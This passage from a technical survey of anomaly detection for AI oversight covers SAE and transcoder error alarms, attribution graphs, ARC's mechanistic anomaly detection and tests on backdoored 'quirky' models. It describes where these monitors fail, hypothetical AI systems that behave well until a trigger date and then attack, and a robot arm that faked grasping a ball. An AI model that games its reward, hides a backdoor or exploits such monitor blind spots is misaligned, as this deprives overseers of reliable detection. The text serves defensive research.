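*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that an SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly with the wrong features. Suppose every activation is a multiple of a single direction v. The obvious dictionary contains v itself, but an SAE can also use two features that lean 60° away from v on opposite sides, because their sideways components cancel and their sum is exactly v. Another SAE can use a pair that leans away in a different plane. Both pairs leave no error, yet the absolute cosine similarity between a feature from one pair and a feature from the other is never above 0.25. Larger angles can make these similarities arbitrarily small, so infinitely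 many dictionaries fit the same data perfectly.

### Random baselines on real activations

Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real activations, mainly from the middle of Gemma 2 2B. Since they could not compare learned features with true ones, they asked whether a trained SAE does better than one that is not free to learn. They built three restricted versions:

- In the frozen decoder version, the feature directions stay at their random starting values.
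- In the soft-frozen version, each direction may move slightly but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- In the frozen encoder version, the weights that decide which inputs activate a feature stay random.

The table gives results for one type of SAE with 160 active features. Concept accuracy measures how well the single best feature identifies a property such as a text's language or sentiment. The editing score measures whether swapping features can change one fact, such as the country a city is in, without changing others.

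| Version | Variance explained | Concept accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 72% | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 66% | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 69% | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 64% | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version matched or nearly matched the trained SAE on every measure, and its features were almost as easy for a language model to describe. Yet it could hardly have learned any particular feature of the network. Korznikov and colleagues calculated a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that any of its 73,728 directions could reach a given, independently chosen direction. The soft-frozen version must have got these results by combining nearly random directions efficiently.

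Explained variance best separated the trained SAEs from the restricted ones. The trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons across models, layers and SAE types, so reconstruction error does reflect some real learning. But a nearly random dictionary still explained 79% of the variance, so an operator can conclude little from a good score alone. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general. None of their tests involved detecting anomalies.

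Researchers can also randomize the network instead of the SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Although the random copies cannot have learned anything about language, explained variance and other SAE quality measures were broadly similar for the trained and random networks, as were the features' interpretability scores.

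The two sets of features differed in one way. Features in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts, while features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. Heap and colleagues suspect that much of what an SAE finds comes from the structure of the text, which even a random network largely preserves. If so, an alarm based on SAE error may respond to unusual words rather than unusual processing. In that case, a perplexity filter might detect the same prompts with far less compute.

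### Good predictions from a different computation

The SAEs discussed so far describe an activation at one point in the network, while a related tool, the transcoder, describes a step of computation. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. A transcoder takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output from a few active features. Its error is the MLP's actual output minus this prediction.

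A transcoder can be accurate on its training data and still calculate its answer differently from the MLP. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, gives an example with a very simple "network" that replaces every number in its input with its absolute value:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

On varied inputs, the transcoder learned this solution. Olah then repeated one input, with 1 in its first three places and 0 everywhere else, so that it made up about 5% of the training data. The transcoder now memorised this input, learning a feature that detected it and produced the whole answer at once. The network itself has no such shortcut and processes each number separately.

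As an invented example of the consequence, suppose the memorising feature adds ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) to each of the first three outputs and no other feature is active nearby.

| Input | Network's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |

The transcoder has zero error on the repeated input, so an alarm based on error would not flag the computation as unexplained. But lowering the first number changes all three of the transcoder's outputs and only one of the network's.

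The Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, differs between the network and the memorising feature even where the error is zero. The network's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while all nine entries are 1 for the memorising feature. When Olah added a training penalty for mismatched Jacobians, the memorising feature disappeared, although some other features remained slightly off.

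A repeated input and pressure to use few features together produced the memorising feature, because that pressure favours a one-feature shortcut. Both conditions can occur in practice. For example, a popular jailbreak template that many users paste into a chatbot could appear thousands of times in a transcoder's training data. The example of the memorising feature proves that a transcoder can have a small error and still give the wrong explanation, but it doesn't show how often real transcoders memorise. Olah has low confidence in all of the note's claims.

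### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Transcoders let researchers trace a computation through several layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), also from Anthropic, builds a replacement model in which transcoders stand in for the MLPs, and uses it to draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible next tokens. Each connection shows how much one node directly raises or lowers another.

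Because transcoders are imperfect, the graph also needs error nodes. Each error node holds the residual of one computational step, which is the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's output at one layer and token. The node connects to later features and to the model's output, so its effects are visible, but it has no incoming connections because nothing in the graph explains where the error came from.

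*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) measured how much error nodes matter on ten samples. With error nodes, the KL divergence between the graph's output and the model's was 0.0014 on average, which is unsurprising because error nodes restore the original values by design. Without them it was 46.96, which means that the two outputs had almost nothing in common. Leaving out the errors at many layers can therefore destroy the prediction, even if each error is tolerable alone.

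Error nodes also allow an alarm to weigh a residual by its effect. Here are two invented prompts with errors of the same size.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Total size of the errors | 5 | 5 |
| Influence of features on the output | 9 | 6 |
| Influence of error nodes on the output | 1 | 4 |
| Share of influence from error nodes | 10% | 40% |

An alarm based on error size would treat the two prompts alike, but one based on the error's share of influence would rank B higher, because more of the model's output on B depends on something the transcoders did not explain. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* calculates the direct effects of features, tokens and error nodes, so an operator can compute this share for any model that has transcoders.

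The graph still leaves out part of the computation. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) explain in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that the connections are exact only if one takes the attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors as given. The graph does not show why the model attended to one token rather than another. If an attack works mainly by redirecting attention, the decisive step might not appear in any feature or error node.

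### A reasoning verifier built on attribution graphs

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested whether attribution graphs can reveal mistakes. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, they had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve problems in written steps and tried to identify the incorrect steps from the graphs. Their method has four stages.

1. Replace the model's MLPs with transcoders that have 131,072 features each, of which 128 can be active at a time.
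2. Draw an attribution graph at the last token of each reasoning step.
3. Summarise the graph in a list of numbers, such as how many features are active, how strong they are and how densely the nodes are connected.
4. Train a classifier on these numbers to separate correct from incorrect steps.

The fourth stage uses labelled mistakes, so this is a supervised classifier, not a pure residual method. The tasks were true-or-false logic expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The table shows the AUROC for each combination of training and test data. The last row gives the strongest of ten methods that did not use graphs.

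| Training data | Logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |
| Best method without graphs | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |

The verifier beat every competing method when its training and test data came from the same task, but it transferred poorly to other tasks. When trained on arithmetic, it did little better than chance on word problems, and when trained on word problems, it did worse than chance on logic. Training on all three tasks restored most of the performance, so one classifier can learn several kinds of mistake, but it needs examples of each.

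Even on arithmetic, the verifier would raise many false alarms. Only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong, and at the threshold that catches 95% of mistakes, the verifier also flagged 37% of correct steps. Out of 10,000 steps, it would catch 114 of 120 mistakes and flag about 3,660 correct steps, so only 3% of the steps it flagged would be mistakes. A stricter threshold would raise that percentage but miss more mistakes.

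It is unclear how much the error nodes contributed. Zhao and colleagues, who also call them residual stream nodes, gave the classifier their total and average influence and the number that remain after pruning the graph. They tested the importance of the classifier's inputs by removing one group at a time on the arithmetic task.

| Inputs removed | AUROC | False positive rate when catching 95% of mistakes |
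|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 37% |
| Node influence and activation | 0.883 | 49% |
| Global statistics | 0.896 | 45% |
| Shape of the graph | 0.909 | 39% |

The first group, whose removal did the most damage, includes the influence of the error nodes. But it also includes the strength of the ordinary features and their distribution over the layers, and the count of error nodes is among the global statistics instead. Zhao and colleagues did not remove the error-node inputs separately, so the error nodes might account for most of the 0.04 drop or almost none of it. The result does not yet support using error nodes alone as an alarm.

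Other findings suggest that many mistakes are not residuals. When the researchers plotted the graph statistics for all steps in two dimensions, the incorrect steps formed a dense cluster inside the wider spread of correct ones. The researchers describe many mistakes as near misses. A detector fitted only to correct steps would have trouble flagging these mistakes because they look like typical correct steps.

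In one example, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) and multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the last 7. The verifier flagged the step, and the researchers traced the problem to one unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model added first and reached the correct answer, 147. The transcoder had a feature for the faulty part, so the cause was visible in the explained part of the graph and not in an error node.

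Zhao and colleagues tested only one model and consider the method far too computationally intensive for routine monitoring, since it requires a graph for every reasoning step. A larger language model produced the GSM8K labels. Its labels matched those of human annotators 84% of the time on a sample of logic and arithmetic steps, so labeling errors may have lowered the GSM8K score.

### Checks for any SAE

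An operator can test an SAE before relying on its error as an alarm. The first three checks need only the SAE, the network and a sample of normal traffic.

1. Predict the squared error from the activation with a linear regression, and separately from the token's identity, its position and the activation's length. If any of these predicts it well, compare the raw score with the excess over the prediction on held-out anomalies.
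2. Add a known direction to normal activations, such as the average difference between two topics, and measure how much of the added squared length appears in the error. If only a tenth does, the existing features have absorbed the rest, and they may absorb a real anomaly as well. Repeat this with directions for rare subjects, which the dictionary is most likely to lack.
3. Replace activations with their reconstructions and measure the change in the output. Compare it with the effect of equally long differences between real activations, since purely random changes make almost any error look harmful.
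4. Train a second SAE on the same data with its feature directions frozen near their random starting values, and run the alarm on both. If they detect anomalies equally well, the learned features are not contributing to the alarm. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a single graphics processor to train each of their SAEs.
5. Randomise the network's weights, train an SAE on the result and run the alarm again. If it still separates anomalies from normal cases, the signal probably comes from the text and not from anything the network has learned to do with it.
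6. For a transcoder, nudge the input slightly in several random directions and check whether its output changes in the same way as the MLP's. Include inputs that occur often in the training data, where the transcoder is most likely to have memorised the answer and where its error will therefore be least informative.

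## Flagging outputs that the usual mechanism does not explain

Mechanistic anomaly detection flags an output that arises for different internal reasons than the same output does on reference data, even if the output looks ordinary. A score based on activations, by contrast, responds to anything unusual inside the network, whether or not it affects the output. Paul Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what a model knows when nobody can rely on its outputs.

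In Christiano's example, cameras film a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. The predicted picture is the same whether the diamond stays in place, a thief swaps it for a fake, or someone tampers with the cameras. The proposal separates these cases in three steps.

1. Collect reference cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault.
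2. Find an explanation of why the model predicts a picture of a diamond in those cases. For a model that simulates physics, it might be that a diamond is a stable arrangement of atoms, so the light it reflects looks the same from one frame to the next.
3. In a new case where the model predicts a diamond, check whether this explanation still accounts for the prediction.

If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the frames still match, but the explanation that the arrangement of atoms stayed stable fails. The frames match only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. Here the explanation serves as the explaining model, and the residual is the part of the prediction it cannot account for.

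Neyman (2023) gives a real case of the same problem in *Heuristic Arguments*. OpenAI tried to train a robot arm to grasp a ball, but the arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball.

### Unusual reasons and unusual inputs

Christiano considers a number f computed from the model's output, such as the predicted probability that the diamond will appear safe. On reference data, f varies around an average E[f]. For a new case x*, he asks how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that normally make f vary.

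Suppose the average is 0.6 and a new case scores 0.9. If a stronger lock accounts for 0.25 of the 0.3 difference, and locks also mattered in the reference data, only 0.05 remains unexplained. If none of the usual reasons apply, the whole 0.3 is unexplained. The output is 0.9 either way, and neither calculation depends on how strange the input looks.

An unusual input can therefore pass without being flagged. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu, who worked on the proposal with Christiano, gave the example of a model that has learned to add and then receives larger numbers than any it has received before. If it adds them by the same method, the detector should not flag the output.

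The detector can also flag an ordinary input. Xu and Filan discussed an AI that checks the date every day, behaves well before day 50 and attacks on day 50. Its training ends on day 40. Any full explanation of its good behaviour during training has to include the fact that the date check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation no longer applies, and the detector could flag the case before anyone knows what the AI is about to do. A perplexity filter would detect almost nothing unusual, since a date is probable text.

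Whether the AI's behavior on day 50 has a new explanation depends on what counts as a separate reason. Filan objected that the AI might have been following one plan all along, to behave well until it could take over, so day 50 would involve no new mechanism. Xu replied that a detailed explanation would list the date check as a separate step. But a detector that flags every changed constant would also flag a harmless model the first time its input contained a new year.

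### Heuristic explanations and surprise accounting

The proposal needs a definition of "explanation" that a computer can apply. A mathematical proof would be the strictest kind, but the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proofs are unworkable for large networks. A proof has to account for every possible interaction between parts of the network, including those irrelevant to the behaviour in question. Each interaction adds a worst-case error, and the guarantee becomes too loose to be useful.

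ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation, which gives a best guess by treating parts as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a relation between them. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but we can estimate a tenth by treating the digits as random, and revise the estimate if someone finds a pattern.

Surprise accounting measures how good such an explanation is. Surprise is again the negative logarithm of a probability, here in bits, so a correctly guessed coin toss has a surprise of one bit. The measure is

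total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term counts the things that had to work out for no apparent reason, such as each free choice in the explanation. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of logic gates that has eight true-or-false inputs and outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of them. The table shows how the total falls as someone notices more of the circuit's structure.

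| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which is TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

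Given the last pattern, one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other. This fully explains the output, because a statement or its negation is always true. The final step depended on noticing the NOT gates, even though noticing them barely lowered the total.

The column of remaining surprise is a residual, and the column before it gives the number of bits needed to write down the explanation. The earlier methods mostly lack such a measure. A table listing all 256 outputs would leave no surprise, but it takes 256 bits to write down, so it is no better than having no explanation. This kind of memorisation cannot be detected from low error alone. For example, Olah's transcoder reproduced a repeated input perfectly by the wrong method.

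The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to set up a general explanation with adjustable parameters, perhaps resembling a sparse autoencoder, and tune it to minimise total surprise while the network trains. The more recent *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the agenda and describes it as mostly set aside for now. The ARC researcher who wrote it thinks nobody has yet turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

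### Rare but innocent reasons

Even with a perfect explanation, the detector could not tell whether a reason that is rare in the reference data is innocent. Christiano raised this problem himself. The invented figures below show why it arises.

| Reason the diamond appears safe | Share of reference cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 98.92% |
| The lock stops a thief | 1% |
| A guard dog stops a thief | 0.05% |
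| A thief tampers with the cameras | 0.03% |

The operator does not know which reasons are bad, but believes that bad ones account for at most 0.1% of the cases. Christiano's rule is to consider every set of reasons that covers 99.9% of the cases, and to flag a new case if any such set fails to explain it. Every set must include the lock, because a set without it would cover only 99%. The guard dog and the tampering each account for few enough cases that a set can omit them, so the detector flags new cases that depend on either one.

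A cleaner reference set helps to some extent. If the operator can be sure that bad reasons account for at most 0.04% of cases, every set has to cover 99.96%. A set can then leave out the tampering but not the dog, which is too common. But no threshold helps if the reference data contain no dogs. An AI that invents a new defence would then raise the same alarm as one that fakes the camera pictures.

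Xu argued that new reasons should be rare if new cases come from the same source as the reference data. After a million clean examples, flagging everything new should produce roughly one false alarm per million cases, and more data would lower the rate further. If the world changes, however, this limit on false alarms no longer applies. Filan gave the example of an attempted coup, which a military AI has never had to deal with, and Xu gave the example of a meteor heading for Earth. An operator would want an AI to respond to the meteor in a new way, but not to take advantage of the distraction.

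Christiano replied that an AI restricted to familiar mechanisms could still be very capable, because it could find plans no human would think of as long as the diamond appeared on camera for the usual reason. He added that false alarms are tolerable in some uses. For example, an operator trying to catch a model that behaved well only during training can flag every unfamiliar case and examine it more closely. That does not work when even a short shutdown would be catastrophic, or when nobody can judge the flagged case.

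In his most ambitious reply, he tries to separate the diamond's safety from whatever caused it. Xu summarised the goal as a diamond that can be in the vault for any reason, as long as it appears on camera for the normal reason. The method needs two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Suppose each reports a diamond half of the time. If they were independent, both would report one 25% of the time. In the reference data, both report one 50% of the time because they respond to the same diamond.

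Any good explanation of the reference data must therefore include the link from the real diamond to both sensors, but it can leave out the rare coincidence of two separate errors. For a new case, the rule also requires explaining each sensor's reading by itself.

- If a new defence saved the diamond, explaining the camera picture means including the defence as a cause of the diamond's safety. The link from the diamond to both sensors then explains why they agree, and the case passes.
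- If a thief manipulated both sensors, the two manipulations explain the two readings separately. The explanation can still leave out their joint occurrence, which hardly ever happened in the reference data. The agreement remains unexplained, and the detector flags the case.

This works only if an explanation divides naturally into parts, like terms in a sum. If the rule allowed any division, someone could always pick out an explanation that omitted the new case, and every case would be flagged. Christiano said that whether the approach works depends on details of explanation and attribution that ARC had not settled, and that ARC had mostly set the approach aside until it settled those details.

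### Alice, Bob and the first detectors

Other researchers have tested simpler detectors on models with two known ways of answering. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions. When the prompt contained the name "Alice", they trained the model to answer correctly. When it contained "Bob", they trained it to follow a faulty rule:

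- For addition, Bob accepts a result if it equals the true sum with its first digit raised by one.
- For capitals, he accepts the most populous city in the region.
- For hemispheres, he places a city in the north if its longitude is above zero.

Bob's rules often give the right answer, so a detector cannot simply look for mistakes. The models are therefore a reasonable small-scale version of the vault, where the same output can have either of two causes.

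The detector worked in three steps.

1. At each layer, train a probe on Alice's easy questions to predict her answer.
2. Combine the outputs of all the probes into one list per question, and fit a Gaussian to the lists from Alice's easy questions.
3. Score a new question by its Mahalanobis distance from the average of those lists.

No step before the test used Bob's questions. The test compared Bob's hard questions with Alice's. Alice's were the normal cases, but they also differed from the reference data. This was a mild check of whether the detector flagged harmless inputs just because they were new, since a detector that flagged every hard question would have done badly.

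The mean AUROC was 0.95 with the best two types of probe and 0.90 with the worst. It was near 1 on most datasets but lower on three (capitals, authors and SciQ, a set of science questions) where the models had not learned to behave very differently for Bob.

### Changing the names

Every reference prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could have flagged Bob's prompts only because they contained a different name, without detecting anything about how the model reached its answer. EleutherAI, the research group where several of the researchers worked, pointed out that real triggers are likely to be much subtler.

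Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose therefore replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" ones in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025). The detector's reference data used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used 12 others from each group. Every name in the test was new to the detector, so an unfamiliar name was no longer a clue.

On Mistral 7B, detection using the Mahalanobis distance of the activations was worse, or at least no better, with the additional names than in the old version on every dataset except modular addition, and on many it was much worse. EleutherAI had also found a significant drop with the original probe-based detector, which somewhat surprised the group because a good probe for the answer should ignore the name. Much of the earlier success therefore probably came from detecting the name.

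The control does not remove the clue entirely. The model's answer still depends on which group a name belongs to, so its activations must carry that information. A detector might respond to it instead of to the faulty rule.

In the published figures, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.828 on Mistral for questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer, and 0.790 where they disagree, so detection did not depend on a wrong answer. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to work this way, since Bob can reach the right answer by the wrong rule. But a detector that merely recognises Bob-like names would also be expected to produce this result, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

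### Results on two models

Johnston and colleagues tested many detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the mean AUROC for those that used only trusted examples. The local outlier factor compares how crowded the area around a new case is with how crowded the areas around its nearest reference cases are. A normalizing flow is an invertible network that maps activations to a simple distribution, which makes their density easy to compute.

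| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Normalizing flow, density | – | 0.581 |
| Normalizing flow, Mahalanobis distance | – | 0.737 |
| SAE features never active on reference data, count | – | 0.737 |

Small differences between these figures mean little. For example, EleutherAI's earlier update had reported 0.871 instead of 0.816 for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral.

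The flow's density did worst, although a flow can describe much more complicated distributions than a Gaussian. The researchers had trained it on activations from the original Llama, before the fine-tuning that created Alice and Bob. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* suggests that either the fine-tuning or the unusual prompts had moved the activations away from the distribution the flow had learned. Refitting a mean and covariance to the flow's outputs on trusted examples raised the AUROC to 0.737, about the same as for the raw activations. An explaining model fitted before a network's last round of training may therefore need refitting. This problem is separate from the general weakness of density scores.

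Detectors that could also use the unlabelled test data did better. The best of them first rescales the test activations with the transformation that makes the reference data vary equally in all directions. It then finds the direction in which the rescaled test data vary most, and combines the distance along that direction with the Mahalanobis distance. It reached 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama.

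An operator could use such a detector to review a week of logs, but not to stop the first attack. The test also favored the detector, because every anomaly came from Bob's single way of answering and so pointed in a similar direction. EleutherAI notes that the detector's advantage might disappear if each anomaly were of a new kind.

Results differ greatly between subjects, which the averages don't show. In the next table, "mean" is the average over detectors and "best" is the highest result from any one detector. NLI is the task of judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another.

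| Dataset | Mistral, mean | Mistral, best | Llama, mean | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| Population | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| NLI | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.529 | 0.558 |
| Hemisphere | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
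| SciQ | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |

On arithmetic, at least one detector was nearly perfect on both models. An operator without labelled anomalies could not have known which one to choose, so the averages across detectors are a fairer measure of performance. On the other five subjects, the Llama averages were close to chance or below it.

Some of these are not failures of detection, because Llama had not learned to answer differently for Bob on NLI, SciQ or Hemisphere, so there was no anomalous behaviour to find. The overall Llama averages appear to include these three datasets, which would lower the averages. Population and Sentiment are the clear misses, because Llama did learn Bob's rule on both.

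For population, the correct answer was "yes" for all of Alice's easy questions and "no" for all of her hard ones, so even the normal test cases were very unlike the reference data. The detectors on Mistral still worked despite this shift, however. Sentiment was difficult on both models, even though it had no such shift.

EleutherAI found that one property of the activations predicted detection well. For each layer, the group measured how far apart Alice's and Bob's prompts were:

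S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / total variance

μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the average activations in the two contexts. If the averages are 3 apart and the total variance is 100, S is 0.09. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that did well with S below 0.01 and few that did badly with S above 0.1. Llama had lower values of S than Mistral.

An operator cannot compute S in advance, because doing so requires examples of the anomaly. But S explains why such different detectors tended to succeed and fail together. EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice and that these methods do not reliably detect, and it lowered the priority of the work.

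The choice of layer also matters. In EleutherAI's first update, the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's Population questions had an average AUROC of 0.635 across single layers, but 1.000 when the group combined the scores of all layers. Combining layers is a sensible default when there are no labelled anomalies to help choose a single layer.

### The overlap between SAE features and distance

One detector counted the SAE features that were active on a test question but never active on the reference data. Across datasets and layers, its AUROC had a correlation of 0.99 with that of the Mahalanobis distance, and the local outlier factor's AUROC had a correlation of 0.97.

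Johnston and colleagues take this as a sign that most activation-based detectors draw the same distinctions. The correlation compares results for whole datasets, so it does not prove that the detectors flagged the same questions. It also covers SAE features at only a few layers, and the SAEs came from the original Llama. Still, the correlation is a reason not to assume that an SAE-feature alarm will catch what a Mahalanobis alarm misses, or the reverse. The researchers did not test the SAE error.

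### What attribution-based features added

An activation can be unusual without affecting the answer. Johnston and colleagues therefore also built detectors on attribution patching, a fast way to estimate how much each part of a network contributes to an output. They applied it to attention heads, the parallel units in a layer's attention part. If a head's output is a and its average output is ā, the estimated effect of replacing a with ā is

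effect ≈ (ā − a) · g

where g is the gradient, which measures how much the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" changes when a changes slightly. Here are two invented heads.

| | Output a | Average ā | Gradient g | Distance from average | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 0) | 1 | −3 |
| Head 2 | (1, 5) | (1, 1) | (3, 0) | 4 | 0 |

A score based on distance would respond mostly to the second head, which has no effect on the answer, while the attribution features record only the first. The detector lists the effects of all the heads in a layer and scores the list in the usual way, with a Mahalanobis distance or a local outlier factor. This is closer to Christiano's question because it takes the output into account, much as an attribution graph weights the residuals in its error nodes by their influence.

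EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of the attribution methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations. With the local outlier factor, attribution features reached a mean AUROC of 0.850 on Mistral, compared with 0.846 for activations. On Llama, they did slightly worse than activations, with 0.730 compared with 0.762.

Attribution features helped where activations failed. On Mistral's NLI questions, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.568 on activations and 0.908 on attribution features. On Llama's Sentiment questions, a related method based on probes also did substantially better than activations. The results of attribution and activation detectors had a correlation of only 0.60, so the two kinds of feature provide partly independent evidence.

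EleutherAI tried two ways of combining activations and effects. When it joined both kinds of feature into one list for the NLI questions, the AUROC fell to 0.468, probably because the thousands of activation values outweighed the much smaller number of effects. Averaging the two detectors' scores instead kept it at 0.909. Across all datasets, though, neither combination beat the Mahalanobis distance on activations alone.

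### How much of the proposal these detectors test

None of these detectors contains an explanation of the model's answers. A Gaussian fitted to activations describes which activations are common on Alice's questions, but not why they lead to the answer "yes". Even the attribution features only list effects, without showing how they combine. Poor results on Sentiment are therefore evidence against these particular scores and don't show that ARC's proposal would fail. Good results on addition don't support the proposal either, since a detector could achieve them by recognising a group of names.

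The faulty behaviour may also be hard to see in activations. EleutherAI suggests that the model might compute both Alice's and Bob's answers to every question and select one at the end. Most of its activations would then be the same whichever answer it gave. Some evidence supports this. By comparing identical prompts with Alice-like and Bob-like names, the group found one connection between layers 30 and 31, near the end of the network, that played a large part in switching between the two answers on several datasets. Finding it required known examples of Bob's behaviour, so a detector could not find it this way.

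Christiano had also suggested harder, more natural tests in which no name reveals the mechanism. For example, a character in a story may give a wrong answer because the model has not learned the right one, or because the model has learned it but the character would not know it. The quirky models do not cover such cases.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) come closer to the original question by asking how far a set of trusted examples can explain the model's output on a new case.

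1. Make many slightly altered copies of the model by sampling weights close to the trained ones.
2. Record the loss of every copy on each trusted example.
3. Record the loss of every copy on the new case, treating the original model's own answer as correct.
4. Average the correlations between the new case's losses and those of the trusted examples. A low average raises the alarm.

If two answers depend on the same mechanism, altering the model's weights should improve or worsen both together. Suppose a trusted example has losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four copies of the model with altered weights. A new case with losses of 2, 3, 4 and 5 on those copies has a correlation of 1 with the trusted example. A new case with losses of 2, 3, 3 and 2 has a correlation of 0, so the trusted example does not explain its answer.

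The researchers tested this method mainly on backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model behave as an attacker chose. On language models, its AUROC was at least 0.98 for every type of backdoor, even when an attacker had altered the model to make its activations look normal. Such changes can make activation-based detectors fail. On image classifiers, the method also beat the best competing defence on a standard benchmark.

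Their explanation is that a backdoor has to work without harming ordinary performance, so it should depend on changes to the weights that have little effect on ordinary answers. This fits an added trigger well, but it fits less well when a model's good and bad behaviour come from the same plan, as in Filan's objection, because altering the weights might then affect both.

The method also does not solve Christiano's main difficulty. A new but harmless mechanism should have a low correlation with the trusted examples too, and Keenan and colleagues report that the method flags images unlike the training data as well as backdoored ones. They count this as a success, but many of the unfamiliar images are harmless. An operator would have to add examples of the harmless ones to the trusted set or review the flagged images by hand.

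## Using a probe's uncertainty as an alarm

A probe that classifies prompts as harmful or harmless can also report how uncertain each classification is. An operator who uses only the classifications may miss an attack unlike any in the probe's training data. An uncertainty alarm relies on such an attack producing high uncertainty, which alerts the operator even if the classification is wrong. The probe then serves as the explaining model, and its uncertainty takes the place of the residual.

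A linear probe multiplies the activation x by learned weights w, adds a constant b and converts the result, called the logit, into a probability:

logit = w · x + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

A logit of 0 gives a probability p of 50%, and a logit of 4 gives 98%. The verdict is "harmful" if p exceeds a threshold. The simplest measure of uncertainty is how close p is to 50%.

The probe's uncertainty is separate from the language model's. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares probes that detect hallucinations by estimating how uncertain a model is about its answers. A probe's estimate that the model is unsure can itself be certain or uncertain. The paper also reports that raw activations were hard to beat as probe inputs on familiar data, while more compressed features held up better on unfamiliar data.

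### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar cases

A probability can be near one half because the category has a fuzzy edge or because there have been too few examples to learn it from. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) illustrates both causes with olives. About 60% of people say that an olive is a fruit, and more examples of fruit would not settle the question. Someone who sees an olive in a martini glass and learns that it is a "blicket" might also be 60% sure that an olive on a tree is a blicket, but only because they have seen a single example.

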